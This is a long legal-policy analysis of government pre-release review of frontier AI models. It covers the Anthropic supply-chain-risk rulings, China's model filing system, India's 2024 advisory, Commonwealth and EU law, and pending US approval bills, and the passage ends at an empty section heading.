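Anthropic did sue after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had been using Claude, Anthropic's main model, under terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop those two restrictions. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate it a security risk. The Pentagon then issued designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

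Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute at issue allowed a designation only when it was "necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk". Hegseth also had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered.

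He had stated that no such measures were available, but the record did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed the company to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with Michael's finding that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

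Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no more dangerous than any other AI model whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. The only remaining basis for calling the company a risk was the Pentagon's lack of trust in it, which Lin thought came mainly from the company's criticism.

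Lin also found violations of due process and the APA, though some of the APA grounds would not be available against an export-control directive. For instance, she held that several agencies' orders to stop using Anthropic's products were not "authorized by law", as section 558 of the APA requires, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from that section. She rejected Anthropic's ultra vires claim, so a developer could not count on that claim if it lost the others.

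The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled for the Pentagon on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it, and Judge Henderson dissented. The court had already refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

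The statute in this case covers the risk that someone may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the list required malicious intent, which Hegseth had not found. According to the company's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling. On that reading, a supplier's motives were irrelevant.

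This reading covers a lot of normal business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any software company could also send updates to its products. The law firm asks whether a cloud provider would become a security risk by threatening to cut off a customer that did not pay.

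Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority also relied on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. Lin had given little weight to one such dispute, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using an ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

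Different statutory wording partly explains why the two rulings conflict, but it doesn't explain their disagreement over retaliation. Lin relied on officials' public attacks on the company and the timing of their actions. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and saw no causal link to Anthropic's views on AI. It also excused the lack of advance process because the matter was urgent, noting that the Iran War began within days of the dispute.

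The judges also drew different conclusions from the unpredictability of AI. At the May argument, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" as she and Katsas questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin thought the same fact counted against the Pentagon, because every other AI supplier's models were equally opaque. Rao's approach would favour the government in a dispute over releasing a model, since officials could nearly always point to something about it they did not understand.

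Both courts treated the designation as reviewable. But the second statute was worded so broadly that the D.C. Circuit majority found far fewer limits on Hegseth in it than Lin had found in the first. A licensing law that allowed refusals for any "security risk" could easily produce the same result.

Both cases, however, began as disputes over what the government buys, and the government can usually choose its suppliers. Lin thought the measures went much further than ending a contract, because they were meant to stop defence contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. An order keeping a model from the public would be even less like an ordinary purchasing decision, so a court might defer less to the government.

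The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, criticized Lin's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a key supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. But he agrees with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

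The D.C. Circuit's decision may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

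### Is "de facto licensing" the right name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It thinks the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer. It also worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

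Cato opposes licensing AI in general but reaches a similar conclusion, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It considers the informal version worse than a formal one. The FDA at least has to base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge those decisions.

The government says the process is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the executive order mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. That description is accurate, but it does not show how officials behaved outside the order.

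The label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request, and the company then waited for clearance that no law required. OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a phased release, but Altman's message indicates that the government's request changed the plan. Anthropic instead received a formal order under an existing statute, though the order may have exceeded what that statute allows.

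Cato also goes too far in saying that the Fable episode shows companies will probably face retaliation if they refuse testing. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, the episode instead shows that a company can cooperate with testing and still lose its model without knowing what standard it failed, which should also worry developers.

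Some critics accept that early review can be justified. De Mooy considers it reasonable in principle because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She wants published thresholds and release by default when time runs out. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access could help officials find dangerous weaknesses sooner, though a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers stay out. These are good reasons to test models before release, but not to make developers guess what result would be good enough.

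Tillipman expects the pressure on developers to come increasingly from government purchasing. An agency could prefer suppliers whose models have gone through the NSA's process, and later make this a condition of its contracts. Federal security reviews for cloud services developed similarly. They began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them. The government would then not need to forbid a release, because a developer that skipped the review would lose federal customers, though it could still sell to the public.

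## How do other legal systems treat approval without stated criteria?

Since 2023, Chinese officials have tested public chatbots before release under a rule that requires only an assessment and a filing from companies. The practice resembles the de facto licensing that developers faced in the United States in 2026, but it applies to far more companies. China also has a general licensing statute that requires licence conditions to be public.

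### Filing a model in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services. An April draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Article 17 of the final version limits this duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 sets no test that a model must pass, but refers to other state provisions for the assessment and to an older regulation on recommendation algorithms for a required filing. The older regulation let companies file up to ten working days after a service went live.

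Chinese officials soon went beyond this, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers. They kept the old filing, which is mostly a formality, and added a much harder one for generative AI products open to the public. A company has to give officials test accounts before launch and may have to retune its model several times until the CAC is satisfied.

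The Guangzhou industry and information technology bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* describes a similar sequence. The provincial office reviews the company's documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the CAC repeats the review. The company gets a filing number only after both rounds. If it fails, it must revise its documents or model and apply again.

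Two specialists on Chinese AI policy disagreed about how close the system was to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many firms merely had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thought the system was closer to a licensing regime, because officials withheld acceptance until they felt sure a model was safe. The Guangzhou procedure fits Sheehan's account better. So does a December 2026 statement by the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau that filing is "an access procedure, not proof of safety" (ITHome 2026, in Chinese).

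The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) counts 1,245 services that had completed the filing by 31 October. Another 955 applications, which use a filed model through an interface, had completed a simpler local registration. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Skipping the process has become riskier. Mondaq's *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* (2026) describes a national enforcement campaign that began in April and made unfiled models one of its first targets.

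### The technical standards

Companies in China know some of the criteria before they file. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Chinese technical document, tells companies to assess their service against its tests and submit the report with their filing. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

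These figures are far more precise than anything the US government published for Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, and a developer can check most of them before applying. They mainly measure a model's output, including whether it stays within the government's political limits, and give officials much less information about whether the model could help someone break into a power station.

Applicants must meet the published pass marks to apply, but officials also run their own tests, and Bit Wise found no official information on what those tests contain. Getting a filing number therefore still depends on an examiner's judgment.

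Police inspections in 2026 also raised doubts about how much the review catches. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports that most inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. The inspections covered models and services that had already gone through filing or registration, and the technical standard also sets pass marks for training data.

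### Does calling it a filing avoid the licensing law?

Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003) requires whoever creates a licence to specify its conditions, procedure and time limit, and which body grants it. Article 16 lets lower-level rules spell out the conditions in a higher law but forbids them to create new licences or add conditions that conflict with that law. Officials must approve an applicant who meets the conditions. If they refuse, they must give reasons and tell the applicant about its right to sue. They normally have 20 days to decide, which can be extended by ten. The legislature revised the law in 2019, and it remains in force.

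The law also allows only national statutes, regulations and decisions of the State Council (China's cabinet), and some local legislation to create a licence. The Interim Measures are ministry rules, which cannot create one. The CAC and its partners therefore had no power to create the filing requirement if it is really a licence, and they have no obvious power to keep a model offline while they examine it if it is only a filing.

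Article 2 defines a licence as permission that officials give for an activity after examining an application. The Guangzhou procedure meets that definition, so its name should not decide whether it is a licence. The CAC could answer that Article 23 of the Interim Measures separately requires providers to obtain any licence required by a statute or State Council regulation, which implies that the filing is not itself a licence. That argument would be stronger if companies could launch while the CAC was still reviewing their models.

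Chinese scholars have criticized the broader practice of using filing requirements as a form of licensing. Wang (2023) argues that a true filing gives the government information without forbidding the activity, and lists "filing-style licensing" among the abuses that harm businesses. A 2025 article, *Review and Exploration of the Filing System for Generative Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proposes that officials only receive the materials and check that the procedure was followed.

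Liu (2025) and Wang disagree about the legal status of a filing. Liu, writing on algorithm filing, proposes classifying it as a factual act, meaning one that does not itself change anyone's legal rights. Wang rejects that label for filings in general and treats them as legal acts. A company whose model the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) holds back would probably find the decision easier to challenge in court under Wang's view than under Liu's.

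The filing label is a weak legal defence, but officials may never have to rely on it, because the CAC rarely needs to defend a refusal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Without a formal refusal, officials have no refusal to explain and the company has no clear decision to challenge in court. The company also has a reason not to sue, because it will need the CAC's cooperation for its next model.

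A pending reform could partly fix the legal basis. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the *Measures for Internet Information Services* (2026), which would be a State Council regulation and could therefore create a licence. The draft would forbid anyone to run an internet information service without approval from the telecommunications authority, and would require services to meet compulsory national standards. CCTV News (2026) reports that it would also require a security assessment of services able to influence public opinion. But the approval covers internet services in general and comes from a different authority, so it would not by itself turn the CAC's review of models into a licence with stated conditions.

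### India's two-week permission requirement

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised platforms that they could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's "explicit permission" (LatestLY, *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*). The advisory did not define "unreliable" or explain what a platform had to show to get permission. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) called it "a rushed foray into AI regulation".

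The advisory's legal basis was doubtful. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories do not create binding rules under Indian law. The ministry tied this one to existing rules that require online platforms to take care over unlawful content. Those rules do not set up a licensing scheme for software, and a court would have had to interpret them very broadly to find one. Platforms still had a reason to comply, because those that break the rules can lose their legal protection against claims over what users post.

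The law firm Fox Mandal noted that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory because of its ambiguities, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The new version dropped the permission requirement and told platforms to label models that might be unreliable.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the quick withdrawal of the permission requirement as a sign of the government's agility. The withdrawal also meant that no court had to decide whether the ministry could require permission at all. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and the government does not appear to have revived the idea of prior permission.

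### Padfield and Roncarelli

Dairy farmers in south-east England complained in the 1960s that the national milk board paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. A statute let the Minister of Agriculture refer such complaints to a committee of investigation, but did not specify when he should. According to PastPaperHero's *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*, he refused to refer this one, partly because he expected political trouble if the committee agreed with the farmers.

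In *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the farmers against the Minister. Lord Reid held that Parliament must have meant the Minister to use his discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act". Judges find that policy by reading the whole statute. Dobson's *Threads of Steel* calls Lord Reid's words one of the foundations of modern public law. The case note *Exercise of Ministerial Discretion* records that Lord Upjohn went through the Minister's reasons one by one. He added that if a minister gives no reasons, a court may conclude that he had no good ones.

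The judges in *Padfield* assumed that a statute always has a purpose and that they could find it, whereas an American court might first have asked whether there was any "law to apply". The committee upheld the farmers' complaint, but the Minister then declined to act on its report, so the farmers gained little in the end.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* (1959). Frank Roncarelli, a Jehovah's Witness, ran a Montreal restaurant that had held a liquor licence for about 34 years. He put up bail for some 380 fellow Witnesses arrested for distributing religious literature. In 1946 Quebec's liquor commission cancelled his licence on the instructions of the premier, Maurice Duplessis, and barred him from ever getting another. The statute let the commission cancel any permit "at its discretion" and specified no grounds for doing so.

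Justice Rand wrote that discretion had to be based on "considerations pertinent to the object of the administration". Posting bail had nothing to do with selling liquor. The court held Duplessis personally liable for more than $33,000 because he had no legal authority to interfere.

*Roncarelli* is a good precedent for a developer whom an official punishes for criticizing the government. It is less useful in the insurance case, where the Director's reason has some connection with AI risk. Neither decision requires officials to publish their criteria beforehand. The Minister and the commission could have kept deciding case by case, as long as their reasons served the statute.

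### When "may" means "must"

In *Julius v. Bishop of Oxford* (1880), a parishioner wanted his bishop to begin proceedings against a clergyman over the way he conducted services. The statute said "it shall be lawful" for the bishop to set up an inquiry, and the parishioner argued that those words obliged the bishop to do so once someone complained.

Lord Cairns held that such words normally only make an action legal, but that the purpose of a power, the conditions for using it, or the rights of the people it is meant to benefit can create a duty to use it. The bishop won because the rest of the statute left the choice to him. The case is the usual authority for reading "may" as "must", although the House of Lords declined to read it that way. American courts look for a similar duty when an applicant seeks mandamus.

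If a statute listed conditions and then said that the Director "may" approve a model, a developer who met every condition could use Lord Cairns's test, and a court could find that the Director had to approve the model. The argument would be much weaker under the sample clause, because the clause has no conditions and Congress would have created the approval power more to protect the public than to benefit developers.

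### How far can officials add conditions?

British planning authorities have long been able to grant permission subject to whatever conditions they "think fit". In *Newbury District Council v. Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981), a council had let a company store synthetic rubber in two old aircraft hangars for ten years, on condition that it then demolish them. The House of Lords held the condition invalid.

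The judges applied three tests. A condition must serve a planning purpose, it must fairly and reasonably relate to the development the authority is permitting, and it must not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it. The council had a planning reason for removing the hangars, because they were ugly, but demolishing them had too little to do with using them for storage.

An insurance condition on an AI model would probably pass the second test, since the policy would cover harm from the same model the developer wanted to release. It could still fail the first test if the statute had nothing to do with compensation. Requiring the developer to retire an older model in return for approval of a new one would more likely fail the second test. Unlike the Director, British planners have an express power to add conditions. In *Ethyl*, an American court relied more on the single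 test Congress had written than on any general rule of relevance.

### The European Union's power to intervene

The EU's AI Act does not require approval of a general-purpose model before release. Providers have to document their models, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks.

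Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, to take measures to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. A provider that does not comply can be fined 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

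Withdrawing a model is the Commission's most drastic measure, but it has the least specific test. Article 93 does not repeat the requirement of a serious and substantiated concern for withdrawals, so only the words "necessary and appropriate" directly limit them. This power only lets the Commission block a model, and general EU law narrows it considerably. The Commission has to act proportionately and give reasons, and a provider can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

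Under the Act, the Commission can also discuss a problem with a provider, accept its commitments and make them binding by a decision. A provider that made an informal promise to American officials in 2026 had no comparable document showing what it had agreed to.

### The insurance refusal in other systems

Because the sample clause states no criteria, a British or Canadian court would look to the clause's purpose. A British court would have to do this because it cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much power. The Director would need to show that requiring insurance served that purpose. If the Director could not show this, the court would normally order a new decision, as an American court would.

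China's Licensing Law requires the conditions for approval to be stated. If a statute stated none, a developer could argue that it had no conditions to meet and that a ministry could not add an insurance requirement through its own rules. However, the Licensing Law is an ordinary statute, so the national legislature could create an exception in a later statute. Officials who treated their review as a filing could also keep returning the application, without ever refusing it, until the developer bought insurance.

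The EU avoids much of the problem by letting developers release models without prior approval. The AI Act does not require providers to carry insurance, so the Commission would have trouble justifying a model's withdrawal solely because its provider was uninsured.

India's 2024 advisory and China's filing practice both depended on companies' cooperation. Indian companies and commentators objected publicly, and the ministry backed down within two weeks. Chinese companies mostly revised their models and applied again. A developer in either position would have little use for *Padfield*, because a court can test an official's reasons only after a decision has been made. Published conditions would help the developer while it was still building the model, but only if officials accepted that meeting them was enough.

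## What review criteria do the proposed AI approval laws contain?

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to give the government a say over frontier models, all of them more specific than the sample clause. Most name the dangers officials should look for, usually cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass killing, but few specify how dangerous a model must be before officials can stop it. Two of the bills would let officials examine a model before release but don't explicitly give them the power to refuse it.

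### The Romney bill of 2024

The fullest review criteria are in a lapsed U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it that December. The bill would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department under a new Under Secretary. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking.

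A developer would first have tested its model with an evaluation designed by the Under Secretary, then submitted the results. The Under Secretary could review them and prohibit the release if the model was found to pose "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The office could not require developers to use the evaluation to test for other kinds of risk.

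The bill required the evaluation to compare each model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do without any covered frontier model. A developer therefore could not easily defend a dangerous model by arguing that its rivals' models were just as dangerous. Anthropic made roughly that argument about Fable 5 in June 2026.

The word "insufficiently" was still vague. The Under Secretary had to write standard scoring rubrics and send them to Congress within a year. Defining the test later would have done developers little harm, because every review had to use the rubrics. Until they existed, the Under Secretary could hardly complete a review and so could not prohibit anything.

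The office would also have checked whether developers met federal cybersecurity standards. A developer that failed them could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill did not make such a failure a ground for prohibiting a model. Following *Ethyl*, a court would probably have stopped the Under Secretary from banning a model just because its developer had broken those standards. A ban for lacking insurance would have been even harder to defend.

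The Under Secretary had 90 days to review a model after accepting the developer's notice, so the office could have given itself more time by accepting notices slowly. The bill outlawed only the release of models that the Under Secretary had prohibited, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly released one. It did not expressly stop developers from releasing a model during the review, although the Secretary of Commerce might have used a separate power to set timelines to make them wait.

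If the Under Secretary prohibited a model, its developer would have received an explanation and could have asked for a second review. The developer could also have appealed to the Secretary, who could change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". The bill did not mention lawsuits by developers, so the APA would have applied by default. A court could have checked the required finding, the test results and the rubrics.

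### Two bills that require access but no approval

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licensing in their earlier framework, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) describes the bill's subjects as national security, civil liberties and labour protections, a much wider range than in Romney's proposal.

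The operative sentence of the bill before the U.S. Senate closely resembles the sample clause. It says nobody may deploy an advanced AI system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) covers the developer's actions, such as giving the department detailed information about the model's training and architecture. The department does not have to make any finding about the model, so a compliant developer could apparently release one that the department considered dangerous.

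The department could still gain some control by deciding whether a developer had supplied enough information. If it kept asking for more, the developer would have to wait or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. A court could handle that dispute more easily than one about safety, since whether a company has handed over a document is mostly a question of fact. But few companies would want to risk the fine, so the bill could lead to de facto licensing even though it doesn't give the department power to approve models.

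U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It defines a frontier model by its actual or potential performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would determine which capabilities meet that definition.

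After 21 days, the developer could release the model regardless of what the NSA found. The NSA would share security guidance that the bill calls voluntary, but the penalty clause makes this less clear. A developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The developer would need the NSA's guidance to stop the fine from growing, but the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to provide it.

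The drafters may have meant to punish only companies that skip testing. A developer that gave access on time would owe nothing, even if the guidance never came. One that missed the deadline would have seven days to avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. But if it kept the model on the market, the size of its fine would depend on when the NSA chose to act. Basing the fine on the number of days without access would avoid this problem.

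### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act is the current bill closest to a true approval law. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered foundation models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

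The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

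This approval is unusual because the NSA would do more than say yes or no. Gottheimer seems to want this. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he said that before companies release new models, the government should test them and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes."

#### Does anything limit the recommendations?

MeriTalk's account of the bill lists the subjects of the review but no test that a recommendation must pass. Such a test might require the NSA to show that a change was necessary to reduce a danger it had found, or that no less burdensome change would work. If the bill has no such test, the NSA's recommendations could require a small filter change or six months of further work before release, or block release altogether.

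The bill would then have two of the gaps found in such statutes. It would list cyber and weapons capabilities as factors without setting a threshold, and it would leave the Commerce Department to write regulations in coordination with the NSA, the Defense Department and other officials. Commerce could set the threshold in those regulations, and developers could try to hold the government to it if it were clear. If Commerce instead left the threshold to the NSA, the agency examining each model would also write the test, one model at a time.

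These conclusions could probably be challenged in court even if they are called recommendations. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Fish and Wildlife Service advised another federal agency to keep minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The agency was technically free to ignore the advice, but the Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts challenge it because the advice changed what the agency could do without risking penalties. An NSA recommendation would have a more direct effect, since the statute itself would block the release until the developer complied.

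A court would also have a clearer basis for reviewing the NSA's recommendations than under the sample clause. A developer could argue that a recommendation to buy insurance went beyond the purpose of the review, because insurance has no obvious connection with hacking or weapons. A recommendation that the model refuse more requests about hacking would be much harder to challenge, because without a threshold a judge could not easily say how many refusals were enough, and the NSA would often want to keep its evidence secret.

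#### The missed deadline

The bill also lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline for finishing the required process. Like the automatic waiver in Ethyl's case, this deemed-approval clause would probably not help a developer against a bad decision made on time. If the NSA were close to the deadline, it could finish its review by issuing broad recommendations.

The deadline's usefulness also depends on whether it covers the later stage, when officials check the developer's claim that it has carried out the recommendations. If it doesn't, a developer could get its list of changes on day 60 and then spend months arguing about whether it had made them. But an understaffed NSA could also let a dangerous model through by falling behind.

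### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Other proposals would let developers release models without permission but give officials the power to intervene. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Each large developer would follow its own published safety framework and decide whether to deploy a model. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The government could issue an emergency order if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk".

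The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something the bill lists, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's control.

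The word "imminent" may add less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk could qualify even if the harm is far off. An official could argue that a model able to help build a weapon poses a present risk from the day its developer releases it. Developers would answer that this reading makes "imminent" redundant, since every catastrophic risk would be present in that sense. Developers would probably have the better argument, because courts try to give each word in a statute some effect. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

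The bill is also unclear about whether a model's help counts as dangerous if other models already offer it. It counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that this excludes anything a rival's public chatbot will do. But a separate exemption for public information covers only information that people can find outside foundation models. The Romney bill's baseline would have ruled out the developer's argument.

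Anthropic has proposed a bill with almost the same thresholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites an October 2026 Politico report, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other department could suspend one.

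This draft would be much better for a developer than the sample clause. The government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything, so there would be no dispute over whether a court may review the decision. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this design, having lost access to two models because of a government letter four months earlier. The draft's exact wording, which is not public, would determine whether it also prevents Commerce from using export controls in the same way.

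Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading labs had caused damage on that scale. The test concerns future harm, so this does not show that the threshold is too high, but officials would have to predict something much worse than anything that has happened. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

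The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". A capable system with excellent safeguards might still meet that standard, because it refers to what the system is capable of. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but this procedural requirement would not narrow the ground for an order.

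Two more proposals are too incomplete to analyze closely. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November 2026. Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the bill uses those words, officials would have to show that the danger was immediate, which the FRONTIER Act's definition does not clearly require.

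The Senate draft comes from John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. Stan, relaying a Reuters report from September 2026, writes that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests.

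"Unsafe" would be a poor criterion by itself. Cruz has said he is concerned about biological and nuclear threats, and a statute that named them would give courts a standard to apply. Otherwise, a judge would have to look for the meaning of "unsafe" in the rest of the statute, perhaps in the duty to prevent catastrophic risks. The right to sue would at least rule out a claim that Congress wanted no judicial review.

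### Who would write the test?

Gottheimer wants government staff to do the testing. He accepts that outside organizations can help developers assess their models, but thinks they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the NSA.

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the review to private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. They would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each evaluator would propose its own benchmarks and methods in a plan, which would have to be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a real threshold, though evaluators would find it hard to quantify either the benefits or the risk.

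The bill's most detailed licensing criteria are for these evaluators. Before licensing one, Commerce would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if it found, for example, that the plan was misleading or that new technology had made the methods obsolete. An evaluator could therefore tell fairly well why it might lose its licence, while a developer under the American AI Security Act would know much less about why the NSA might delay its model.

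Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a federal AI agency patterned on aviation regulation. Under US aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration writes minimum safety standards and must certify an aircraft design when it finds that the design meets them and performs properly. If Congress copied that arrangement for AI, the agency would write its own approval standards and have to follow them until it changed them. It would have far less evidence to work from than the engineers who write aviation standards, who can draw on a century of crashes.

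Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has instead suggested a standards body outside the government, which would write the test and be funded by the companies that have to pass it. American brokers already fund a similar regulator, FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules. An AI body would need similar supervision, because under *Consumers' Research*, private parties may make recommendations only if an agency keeps the final decision.

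Both designs leave the criteria to be written after Congress creates the body, so Congress would have to decide whether developers could release models in the meantime.

### The proposals compared

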